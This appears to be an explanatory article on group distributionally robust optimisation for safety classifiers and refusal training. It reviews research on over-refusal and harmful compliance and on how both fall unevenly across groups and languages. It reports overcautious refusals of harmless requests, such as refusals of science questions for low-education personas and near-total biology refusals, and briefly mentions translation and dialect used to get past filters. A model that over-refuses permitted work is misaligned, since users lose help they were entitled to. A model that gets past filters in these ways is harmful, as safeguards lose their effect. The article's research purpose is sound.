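# Distributionally robust optimisation for safety classifiers and refusal training

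## Average training, worst-group training and the two kinds of safety error

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of methods for making decisions or training models when the data they will be used on is uncertain. Ordinary training minimises average error over the data as a whole, while DRO minimises error under the worst of a set of plausible data distributions. In machine learning, these distributions are often different mixtures of known groups of data, such as languages or topics. Group DRO trains a model to reduce its error on whichever group it currently handles worst. This matters for AI safety because the systems that keep language models from helping with harmful requests can make most of their mistakes on a few kinds of user or subject.

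### Two safety systems and their errors

A safety classifier is a model that labels a text, a prompt or a response as harmful or harmless. Developers call it a guard model when they place it around a language model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on one such system, describes guard models as external classifiers that inspect a request before the language model generates anything and help decide whether to allow, block, log or escalate it.

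A guard model makes a false positive when it blocks harmless text and a false negative when it lets harmful text through. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) illustrates the danger of judging by surface wording with a question about how to kill a frozen process on a computer, which a guard model may block because of the word "kill". *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) ran several off-the-shelf guard models over 669,280 prompts that asked for misinformation, and two of the models typically flagged fewer than 10% of them. How many of the unflagged prompts count as false negatives depends partly on whether the guard's own policy covers misinformation, a common difficulty in comparing these systems.

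Refusal training teaches the language model itself to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the form that OpenAI used for years, in which the model learns either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. For example, it should apologise and decline when asked how to make a bomb. A false positive is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request, and a false negative is harmful compliance, which means answering a harmful one. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives an example of each. A Llama model declined to help someone set up a website for debate about contested subjects. A DeepSeek model was asked which words best describe the mentally ill, with only sets of insults as options, and it chose one.

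The boundary a model learns between answering and refusing can be fragile. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical information about pyrotechnics in two phrasings. The model answered the neutral phrasing in full and refused the more suspicious one. OpenAI has since trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a response's safety score by its helpfulness score, so that the model can give a partial, general answer instead of having to choose between a full answer and a refusal. Both errors can still occur in a milder form, since a response can withhold too much from a harmless user or give too much to a harmful one.

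When a single classifier has an adjustable cut-off, a stricter setting blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Across 21 openly available models, however, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032). On OR-Bench, a set of prompts near the boundary, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and complied harmfully with 0.30% of toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B had rates of 0.26% and 29.71%. Airavata, a model from India, did badly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%. A refusal rate alone is therefore a very poor measure of safety. Some developers already report the two errors separately, including Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in its assessment of Claude Opus 5.

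### How an average hides a group

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's output is on one example. For a classifier the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label: about 0.11 if it gave that label 90%, and about 2.3 if it gave it 10%. Average training, known in the field as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $N$ training examples:

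$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a text, $y_i$ its correct label and $\ell$ the loss. Every example has the same weight, so a group (a subset of the data defined in advance) counts in proportion to its size.

Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests, 9,000 from a large group and 1,000 from a small one. It handles the large group with 97% accuracy and the small group with 70%, so its average accuracy is 94.3%. The small group accounts for a tenth of the requests but 300 of the 570 errors. A developer then finds a change that raises accuracy to 98% on the large group and lowers it to 62% on the small one. The average rises to 94.4%, so a developer choosing by average accuracy would adopt the change. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group, falls from 70% to 62%, so a developer choosing by that measure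 would keep the original model.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call this pattern representation disparity, and give the example of speech recognisers that work well overall but poorly for minority accents. They also show that the disparity can grow if people who get bad results stop using a system, because they then stop supplying data and the next version serves them worse. In one of their simulations, two groups began with 1,000 users each and nearly equal accuracy. Chance fluctuations then favoured one group, and after 500 rounds of retraining on average loss, the other had almost no users left.

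The average trigger rate of a deployed safety system can hide large differences between topics, as it did for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic reported at launch that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but also that most requests about biology and chemistry would go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company accepted many false positives because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and announces an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Because Anthropic chose this gap as a matter of policy, a different training objective would not have removed it, but average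 training can produce equally wide gaps that nobody intended.

Such gaps can come from small numbers or from spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but do not determine it. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built an example from photographs of birds. They placed most waterbirds on water backgrounds and most landbirds on land, leaving only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training pictures. A network could therefore get most pictures right from the background. One produced by average training scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

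Safety data contain similar shortcuts. Dangerous-sounding words usually accompany dangerous requests, so a classifier that relies on them will do well on average but wrongly flag harmless requests from nurses, novelists and system administrators. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that language can become a shortcut if the training data associate a foreign language or script with attacks. Its developers therefore included both harmful and harmless examples in each of their 46 languages, and paired each harmful subcategory with harmless prompts on the same topic and in similar vocabulary.

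### Whose error rate?

"Group" has at least three meanings in this field, and a result about one of them does not automatically hold for another.

Sometimes the group is a set of users who speak a particular language or dialect, or who state an identity. The speakers with minority accents in Hashimoto and colleagues' work are an example. When a safety system fails these users, they get worse service than others.

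Other work groups prompts by the people they are about, regardless of who wrote them. Al Hasan and Biswas, for example, compare prompts about women, Muslims, Jews and people with mental disabilities. With groups defined this way, harmful compliance produces insults aimed at people who may never have used the system, and over-refusal makes it hard to discuss them.

A group can also be a kind of request, defined by harm category, wording or format. Yuan and colleagues assume that every safety-related prompt has a category such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and *HaloGuard 1.0* divides its subject matter into 2,940 subcategories. These groups don't depend on anyone's identity, but poor performance on the biology group would still affect biologists.

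One text can belong to groups defined by writer, by subject and by format. Al Hasan and Biswas quote a prompt whose writer declares love for their people and pride in being Jewish, which Llama-3-8B refused, saying that a reply might seem discriminatory. That writer belongs to the group the prompt is about. The writer of an antisemitic prompt usually does not, but the label "mentions Jews" covers both prompts. Language is the hardest case, because a prompt in Bengali may come from someone who speaks Bengali at home or from an English speaker who has translated a harmful request to try to get past a filter. The language tells us who is writing in the first case but is only a format in the second.

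Whichever kind of group a developer picks, splitting it again by the correct label exposes errors that are easy to miss in the group's overall accuracy. If a group contains 900 harmful requests about explosives and 100 harmless ones, a model that refuses all 1,000 is right 90% of the time. After the split, the same model scores 100% on the harmful requests and 0% on the harmless ones, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. A model that answers every request also has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, because it gets every harmful request wrong. Sagawa and colleagues form their groups this way, with one for every combination of attribute and label.

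The split can produce many groups. Ten languages, five harm categories and two labels make a hundred, and some will contain only a handful of examples. The split also assumes that the correct label is known. This is true for a question about killing a computer process, but less clear for dual-use requests, where the same information serves a researcher and an attacker. Yuan and colleagues concede that judgements of intent can be subjective, and if an example's label is disputed, so is its group.

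### Preparing for the worst mixture

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) picks the decision with the best expected result under the worst probability distribution in a chosen set. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed what became robust optimisation, which ignores probabilities and chooses the decision whose worst outcome across a list of possible conditions is least bad. That can be far too cautious, because a freak event counts as much as a likely one. DRO is a compromise between robust optimisation and ordinary averaging, since it keeps probabilities but allows for uncertainty about the true distribution. From 2013 Aharon Ben-Tal and others defined the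 set of distributions as a neighbourhood around the observed data, whose size the user can adjust.

In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, the mixture of the two groups is uncertain. If the small group grew to half of all traffic, the first model's accuracy would fall from 94.3% to 83.5%. If it became all of the traffic, accuracy would be 70%. No other mixture gives lower accuracy, so preparing for the worst mixture is the same as preparing for the worst group.

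In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016, presented at a conference in 2018), Hu, Niu and colleagues proved that for classification, under broad conditions, the neighbourhood version of distributionally robust optimisation produces the classifier that is best for the original training distribution. This happens because the adversary can reweight each example separately, and puts more weight on those the model already gets wrong. Hu and colleagues therefore asked the user to sort the data into groups and let only the proportions of the groups change.

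Grouping by label covers label shift, which *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (2020) defines as a mismatch between the labels seen in training and those encountered in use. On the standard "adult" dataset, average training gave an error rate of 15.3% on the usual mixture and 30.4% under the worst permitted label shift. The grouped method of Hu and colleagues gave 18.7% and 19.1% respectively.

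Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, applied worst-group training to models that generate text, with topics as the groups. A model trained only on Yelp reviews reached a perplexity of 32 on reviews (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). When 90% of the training text was news instead, perplexity on reviews rose to 43. Training for the worst mixture of topics lowered it by 5.5 points. Some topics are inherently harder to predict, so training that targets the highest loss will focus on them even when no improvement is possible. This problem is likely to arise in safety work too. They corrected for it by comparing the loss on each topic with an estimate of the best achievable loss.

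Sagawa and colleagues then used group DRO to train large neural networks on the bird photographs, celebrity faces and pairs of sentences. It raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, but only when they kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly.

None of these experiments involved a safety classifier or refusals, so they don't show whether training for the worst-off group can reduce over-refusal and harmful compliance where they are most common by enough to justify the loss in average accuracy.

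## Where safety failures fall unevenly, and why

Researchers have found that failure rates vary with who a prompt is about, who writes it, and what kind of request it makes. The evidence is stronger for the people a prompt is about than for the people who write it. Researchers can easily swap "Mexicans" for "Canadians" in a prompt and see whether the answer changes, but studies of users mostly rely on invented users, and some of the effects they report are much weaker in newer models.

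### People the prompts are about

In their May 2026 audit of 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas collected over 7.1 million responses to English prompts from four test sets. Most of the prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of about 251,000 statements about 13 groups, including Muslims, women and people with physical disabilities. Half of the statements are toxic. Two language models sorted the responses into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance.

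Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos. Airavata had the widest gaps in harmful compliance. It complied harmfully with 4.22% of toxic prompts overall, but with 2.58% of those about Asian people and 8.99% of those about people with mental disabilities.

A comparison of raw refusal rates can mislead if the prompts about one group are more toxic than the prompts about another. Suppose a model refuses 90% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 80% of the prompts about Asian people are toxic but only 40% of those about women, the model will refuse 74% of the prompts about Asian people and 42% of those about women, although it treats them identically. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore calculated an adjusted rate for each group $g$:

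$$P_{\text{adj}}(\text{refusal} \mid g) = \sum_{t} P(\text{refusal} \mid g, t)\,P(t)$$

Here $t$ is either toxic or harmless, and $P(t)$ is the share of prompts of that type in the whole test set, not within the group. If the two groups in the example have the same number of prompts, the adjusted rate is 58% for both. On ToxiGen, the adjustment changed refusal rates by at most about 1.2 percentage points in the group-by-group results. The 16.32% figure covers only harmless prompts, so it needs no adjustment.

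Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models in general protect people with disabilities less well than racial and religious groups, but their group-by-group results clearly support this only for Airavata. DeepSeek-R1-7B's rate of harmful compliance was lowest on prompts about mental disability (0.05%) and highest on prompts about Jewish people (0.59%). For Jais and Silma, two models from the Middle East, women were the least protected group. Developers therefore have to test their own model to find out which group it protects least.

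The over-refusal figures are more reliable than the harmful-compliance figures, because the two judges agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (r = 0.990) but poorly on harmful compliance (r = 0.356). One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%, a gap several times larger than any difference between groups for this model.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) suggests why harmful compliance and over-refusal were almost uncorrelated in the audit. The 13 models in the study differed greatly both in how well they told safe requests from unsafe ones and in how readily they refused. Refusing more readily lowers harmful compliance but raises over-refusal, while better discrimination lowers both, so the correlations they produce can cancel out in a mixed set of models.

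The same distinction matters within a model. If a model is too quick to refuse prompts about one group, a more lenient cut-off for that group would help, but it would also lead to some harmful compliance. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, prompts about Jewish people had the highest over-refusal rate and nearly the highest harmful-compliance rate. This looks more like difficulty telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, which no change of cut-off can fix, although the harmful-compliance rates are so low that the pattern may be noise.

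Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided unequal prompts by changing only the group's name. They inserted each of 41 group names into 800 templates for harmful requests, such as a request for a dialogue that belittles the group, which gave 32,800 prompts. They tested GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with Gemini at two safety filter settings. The models should have refused every prompt, so a lower refusal rate for a group meant weaker protection for that group.

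Khorramrouz and Levy compared refusal rates across groups defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion and nationality in each of the four model set-ups. They found significant differences in 15 of the 16 tests, all except gender in GPT-4o. Mexicans, Jews and transgender people were among the groups with the highest refusal rates, and Americans, Canadians, the French, men and Taoists were among those with the lowest. In one pair of prompts, a model refused to list stereotypes about Mexicans and then listed some about the French. Each test used thousands of prompts, so even modest gaps would be statistically significant.

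They also combined groups, for example into "Mexican men". When one group had a high refusal rate and the other a low one, the combined rate was generally close to the high one. Their automated labelling matched human annotators very well on refusals (an F1 score of about 98%, where F1 combines precision and recall) but only moderately on partial refusals and compliance (52% to 58%), so the comparisons of outright refusals are the most reliable results. A worst-group objective applied to these data would concentrate on requests that insult Americans or Taoists, groups that most readers would not expect to be the worst off.

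### People who write the prompts

Companies rarely publish refusal rates by user, so most researchers describe an imaginary user to the model and then ask a question. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 and more than 225,000 requests in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*. The model refused right-leaning political requests 44% of the time when the user had a conservative biography and 76% of the time when the user had a liberal one. For left-leaning requests, the rates were 68% for conservative users and 40% for liberal ones. Even support for an American football team changed the refusal rate, roughly in line with the politics of the team's fans.

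Li and colleagues also found that the model refused requests for illegal or censored information more often when the user was young, female or Asian-American. This result is weaker because each identity had only five biographies, all written by ChatGPT, and two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group could produce significantly different refusal rates on these requests. They also kept only requests that the model refused for some users but not others, so the gaps in ordinary use are probably smaller.

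*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested models on ordinary multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, which contained little to justify a refusal. Claude 3 Opus nevertheless declined almost 11% of them when a biography presented the user as a foreigner with little education and limited English, compared with 3.61% without a biography. One refusal included the explanation that the terminology seemed outside the user's experience in a small village. GPT-4 and Llama-3-8B showed no such rise.

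Later work suggests that the choice of model affects refusals more than the persona does. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 personas on 16 openly available models. Refusal rates averaged 14.67% for a Black persona and 4.24% for an able-bodied one. But on the task of rating how offensive a text is, they ranged from 87.36% for Llama-2-13B to zero for Qwen2.5-32B. Newer Llama and Qwen models hardly refused, although Google's Gemma 2 refused more than its predecessor. The researchers suspect that earlier studies overestimated persona effects. However, the models were playing these personas themselves, so the results are only indirect evidence of how models treat users.

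*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compared stating an identity with signalling it through dialect. Haq and Saldías asked two models to complete sentence fragments from Wikipedia. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma-3-12B refused users who claimed to be Black men 7.5 percentage points more often than users who claimed to be White men. When users stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American English, the gap shrank to 0.6 points.

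Haq and Saldías's counts suggest that leaving out the biography, rather than using the dialect, caused most of the drop in refusals that they call a "dialect jailbreak". The stated Black identity produced 630 evasive answers from 2,219 prompts, the dialect produced 116, and standard English with no biography produced 95. Only 38 of the 1,743 responses that they counted as refusals were explicit. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, so the study is better evidence about uneven service than about safety training.

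*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, when asked to judge people from their tweets, refused 42% of prompts in African American English and 39% of those in standard English. Two other models almost never refused. Fairness training then cut the rates to 5.46% and 2.85%. The absolute gap narrowed slightly, but the model was now almost twice as likely to refuse prompts in African American English as those in standard English.

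The results of all these studies depend on how they signal identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that responses varied more between cues for the same group than between groups under the same cue. According to *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), explicit statements of identity, which real users seldom make, produce larger disparities than subtler cues. A developer who built groups from prompts that begin "I am a Black man" could improve the model's response to that phrase but do little for Black users.

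### Languages

The evidence on languages is more consistent. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that safety training is much less effective in languages with little training data than in English.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap in ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Yorùbá. A language model, Grok 3, generated scenarios for each country and safe and unsafe prompts for each scenario. Native speakers then checked the scenarios, labelled the prompts and reviewed the translations. Each prompt also exists in English, so a difference in scores reflects the language rather than the subject. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the responses from 0 to 100.

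| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety gap is about 2 points for the best model and 44 for the worst, so it is not inevitable in these languages. GPT-5.6 Luna may have benefited from a judge by the same developer, but that would not explain why its scores in the two settings are so close. The small, freely available models that a local developer could afford to run had some of the widest gaps.

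Specialised guard models did worse than general language models at classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. In the African languages, nearly half of the guard models had F1 scores of 53.1% or lower, which is not much better than guessing because about half the prompts were unsafe. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while other guards flagged too many harmless ones.

Over-refusal can be worse in English. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 neutral prompts about social groups in English and Swahili. It refused 169 of the English prompts, including 17.8% of those about "Black person", and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language. English speakers were the worse-off group for GPT-5.2 on this test, so a developer has to check both over-refusal and under-refusal before deciding which language needs help.

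### Kinds of request

Refusal rates also differ between tasks. The models that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested refused 1.37% of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, 5.64% of requests to rate politeness and 14.68% of requests to rate offensiveness. All three tasks are harmless, but the last requires the model to read offensive text, as content moderators and researchers do.

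Guard models that check responses have a related weakness. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found training data in which refusals of harmful prompts were almost always labelled harmless, and they found that guards had learned to associate refusals with that label.

Some categories of harm are harder to recognise than others. When Azime and colleagues asked models to sort prompts into ten categories, the models scored far lower than when they only had to choose between safe and unsafe, and they repeatedly scored lowest on systemic and ethical risk. A model might still refuse such a prompt without identifying its category, but a developer who used an automatic classifier to assign harm-category groups in these languages would put many examples in the wrong group.

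### Four causes

Gaps of the same size can have different causes, and worst-group training can address only some of them.

One cause is a shortage of examples. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that safety datasets contain many attacks on prominent racial and religious groups but few on people with disabilities. They could not inspect the training data, so this remains a guess, and their uneven results on disability weaken it. The shortage is better documented for African American English, which makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, according to earlier research that Haq and Saldías cite. Worst-group training can give scarce examples more weight but can't add variety, and a large model may memorise a few dozen examples without learning anything that generalises.

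Of the causes of uneven failure, worst-group training is best suited to spurious correlations. If most comments that mention Muslims in a dataset are toxic, a classifier can learn to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. Harmless comments that mention Muslims are counterexamples to this rule. If a developer makes them a separate group, worst-group training can force the model to learn from them. This approach has raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. It works only if the data contain enough counterexamples and someone has defined the group.

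Worst-group training can make matters worse when the labels are biased. Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that annotators of several widely used datasets had disproportionately marked tweets in African American English as offensive, and that classifiers trained on those labels reproduced the bias. Annotators were less likely to call such a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its dialect.

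Similar bias can enter language model training through reward models, which score responses so that training can favour the better ones. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on texts in African American English. The models also often scored these texts lower than their equivalents in standard English.

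Suppose annotators have marked 100 comments in African American English as toxic, but 30 of them are harmless. A classifier that judged every comment correctly would score only 70% on this group, because its 30 correct decisions would be counted as errors. If that were the lowest score of any group, group DRO would give these comments more weight and push the classifier towards flagging the 30 harmless ones. Measured worst-group accuracy would rise while the classifier became more biased against speakers of the dialect. The remedy is to correct the labels before training.

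The last cause is poor language ability. A model that can barely read Twi cannot reliably tell a harmful request in Twi from a harmless one. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with a harmful prompt only because their answers were garbled or incomplete. Simply counting unhelpful answers would treat these failures as successful refusals. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 8.4 for language quality suggests that much of its safety gap comes from poor language ability.

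Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the problem inside models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, known as a hidden state. They averaged the hidden states for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference, $r_{\text{en}}$, is the direction in which harmfulness moves the model's state in English. They calculated a corresponding $r_{\ell}$ for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and then measured how much of the English direction each language retained:

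$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

A language would score 100% if it moved the model's state exactly as English does. At the layer they report in detail, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language scored below 10%, and about half were negative. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at about 27%. These figures describe internal states, not refusals. A model could in principle represent harm in Hausa along some other direction. But the figures fit the behaviour that Azime and colleagues observed, and they suggest that these languages produced little of the internal signal that refusal training in English relies on.

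A model cannot learn a language from a few hundred refusal examples, however heavily they are weighted. A worst-group objective would still give that language the most weight for as long as its loss stayed highest, taking weight from groups that further training could help. The correction that Oren and colleagues used for inherently hard topics would prevent this but would not narrow the language gap.

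## How group DRO trains a model

Suppose a safety model is partway through training. Its average loss is 0.2 on harmful requests in English, 1.0 on harmful requests in a rare language, and 0.6 on harmless requests that sound harmful. These groups make up 80%, 5% and 15% of the training data. Average training and group DRO would combine these three losses differently.

### From an average to a maximum

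Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss on group $g$, $\alpha_g$ that group's share of the training data, and $m$ the number of groups. Average training looks for

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{g=1}^{m} \alpha_g L_g(\theta)$$

This is the earlier ERM formula with the examples sorted by group. In the example, the average loss is 0.30, and the rare language contributes only 0.05 of it. If the model learned to handle the rare language perfectly, the average would fall to 0.25. Lowering the English loss from 0.2 to about 0.14 would do the same.

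Group DRO replaces the fixed shares with weights $q_g$ and scores each model under the weights that are worst for it:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{q \in \Delta_m} \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\Delta_m$ is the set of all weights that are non-negative and add up to 1, so each choice of $q$ is a possible mixture of the groups. The sum is a weighted average of the group losses. A weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, and it equals that number when all the weight is there. The objective therefore reduces to

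$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

In the example, the worst-group loss is 1.0. Until the loss on the rare language falls to 0.6, only reducing that loss can lower the worst-group loss.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, but the trained model doesn't receive group labels when it is used. It has to handle the rare language with the same parameters it uses for everything else.

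To lower the maximum, Sagawa and colleagues kept the weights in the objective and let them change gradually. Another way would be to find the worst group at every step and train only on that group. Oren and colleagues' algorithm for topics worked roughly like this, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

### The training loop

From an initial set of weights, their algorithm repeats four steps:

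1. Pick a group at random, with the same probability for each, and draw an example $(x, y)$ from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by the exponential of a step size times the loss: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta; x, y))$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Update the model: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; x, y)$.

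The gradient $\nabla \ell$ is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, so subtracting it from the parameters lowers the loss. The group's weight determines the size of the change. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues process a small batch of examples at each step, and training takes less than 5% longer than training on the average loss.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, write the weight update in a form that uses the losses of all the groups at once, which is easier to follow by hand. With equal starting weights and a step size $\eta_q$ of 0.5, the example works out as follows:

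| Group | Loss | Starting weight | Multiplier, exp(0.5 × loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.27 |
| Harmful, rare language | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.65 | 0.40 |
| Harmless but sounds harmful | 0.6 | 0.33 | 1.35 | 0.33 |

The model then moves against $0.27\,\nabla L_1 + 0.40\,\nabla L_2 + 0.33\,\nabla L_3$. The rare language's weight of 0.40 is eight times the 0.05 it would have in average training. Most of that increase comes from starting with equal weights, and only the rise from 0.33 to 0.40 comes from the loss.

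The one-example version is noisier. If the first draw came from the rare language, that group's weight would rise to 0.45. If it came from English, the English weight would rise to 0.36 despite the low loss. But the groups are drawn equally often in the long run, so those with higher losses end up with larger weights.

If the three losses stayed the same for ten updates, the weights would become 0.02, 0.87 and 0.12. In real training, the model would improve on the rare language as that group's weight grew. But the weights depend on the sum of all past losses, so they respond with a delay. If the rare language's loss dropped to 0.4 after those ten updates, while the loss on harmless requests stayed at 0.6, the two weights would take another 20 updates to become equal.

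The step size $\eta_q$ controls how much the group weights change in response to the group losses. At zero, the weights never change, and the method amounts to sampling every group equally often. At a very high value, nearly all the weight goes to the group with the largest total loss so far.

### Networks that fit all their training data

The loop has an effect only while the model still makes errors on its training data. A large network can often fit every training example almost perfectly. All the losses are then close to zero, so each multiplier is close to $\exp(0) = 1$ and the group weights barely change. The gradients are also close to zero, so the group weights have little effect on training. A model with zero loss on every example minimises both the average and the maximum loss, so the two objectives don't favour different models.

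Sagawa and colleagues ran into this problem on all three of their datasets. On Waterbirds, the bird photographs from the first section, group DRO still kept some advantage. In CelebA, the task was to tell blond hair from dark, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs of celebrities showed blond men. In MultiNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually accompany contradictions. In the smallest group, with 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs, the pairs contain such a word but the second sentence follows from the first.

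"Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" describes training ResNet50 networks on images and BERT on text until they fitted the data. Ordinary average-loss training and group DRO both reached at least 99% training accuracy in every group, but both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on new CelebA photographs. The networks had learned the small groups' training examples without learning much that carried over to new ones.

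The remedy was to prevent the network from fitting every training example, using either an $\ell_2$ penalty or early stopping. The penalty adds $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss to discourage large parameters. Sagawa and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. For the image networks, early stopping meant a single pass through the training data. Either restriction forces the network to get some training examples wrong, and the objective influences which ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, worst-group training accuracy was 35.7% under average training and 97.5% under group DRO.

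The accuracies on new data were as follows, in per cent:

| Dataset and training | Worst group, average training | Worst group, group DRO | Average, average training | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| CelebA, usual settings | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
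| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| MultiNLI, usual settings | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

The best-known of these results is from CelebA with early stopping, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 25.0% to 88.3% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.8%. This comparison somewhat overstates group DRO's advantage, because stopping early had made average training perform worse. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned the two methods separately, worst-group accuracy was 47.8% for average training and 88.9% for group DRO, still a gap of 41 percentage points.

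The table also shows that the two restrictions don't always help, and that group DRO can have some effect without them. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by almost 17 points at the usual settings. On MultiNLI, only early stopping helped, and a stronger penalty left BERT's worst-group accuracy the same or lower. Developers usually fine-tune language models for only a few passes, so a safety classifier built on one may get some of the benefit of early stopping by default.

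Both networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards, but the reason for the failure is not specific to them. Zhai and colleagues proved that a whole class of methods that reweight training examples, including group DRO, produces nearly the same model as average training if a sufficiently wide network trains for long enough. The idea is easiest to see in a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each update adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters. If no input is a linear combination of the others, only one linear combination of the inputs fits all the examples exactly. Reweighting the examples therefore changes only the path that training takes to that solution. When Zhai and colleagues tested this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, average training, fixed reweighting and group DRO all arrived at the same parameters.

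Zhai and colleagues' proof for neural networks requires a small learning rate and weights that settle at values above zero. It describes where training ends up, so it doesn't rule out an advantage earlier in training, which may be why group DRO kept one on Waterbirds. They also showed that the penalty has to be strong enough to noticeably lower accuracy on the training data. *Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers* instead changes the loss function so that the weights still affect the result when the network fits all its data.

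### Adjusting for group size

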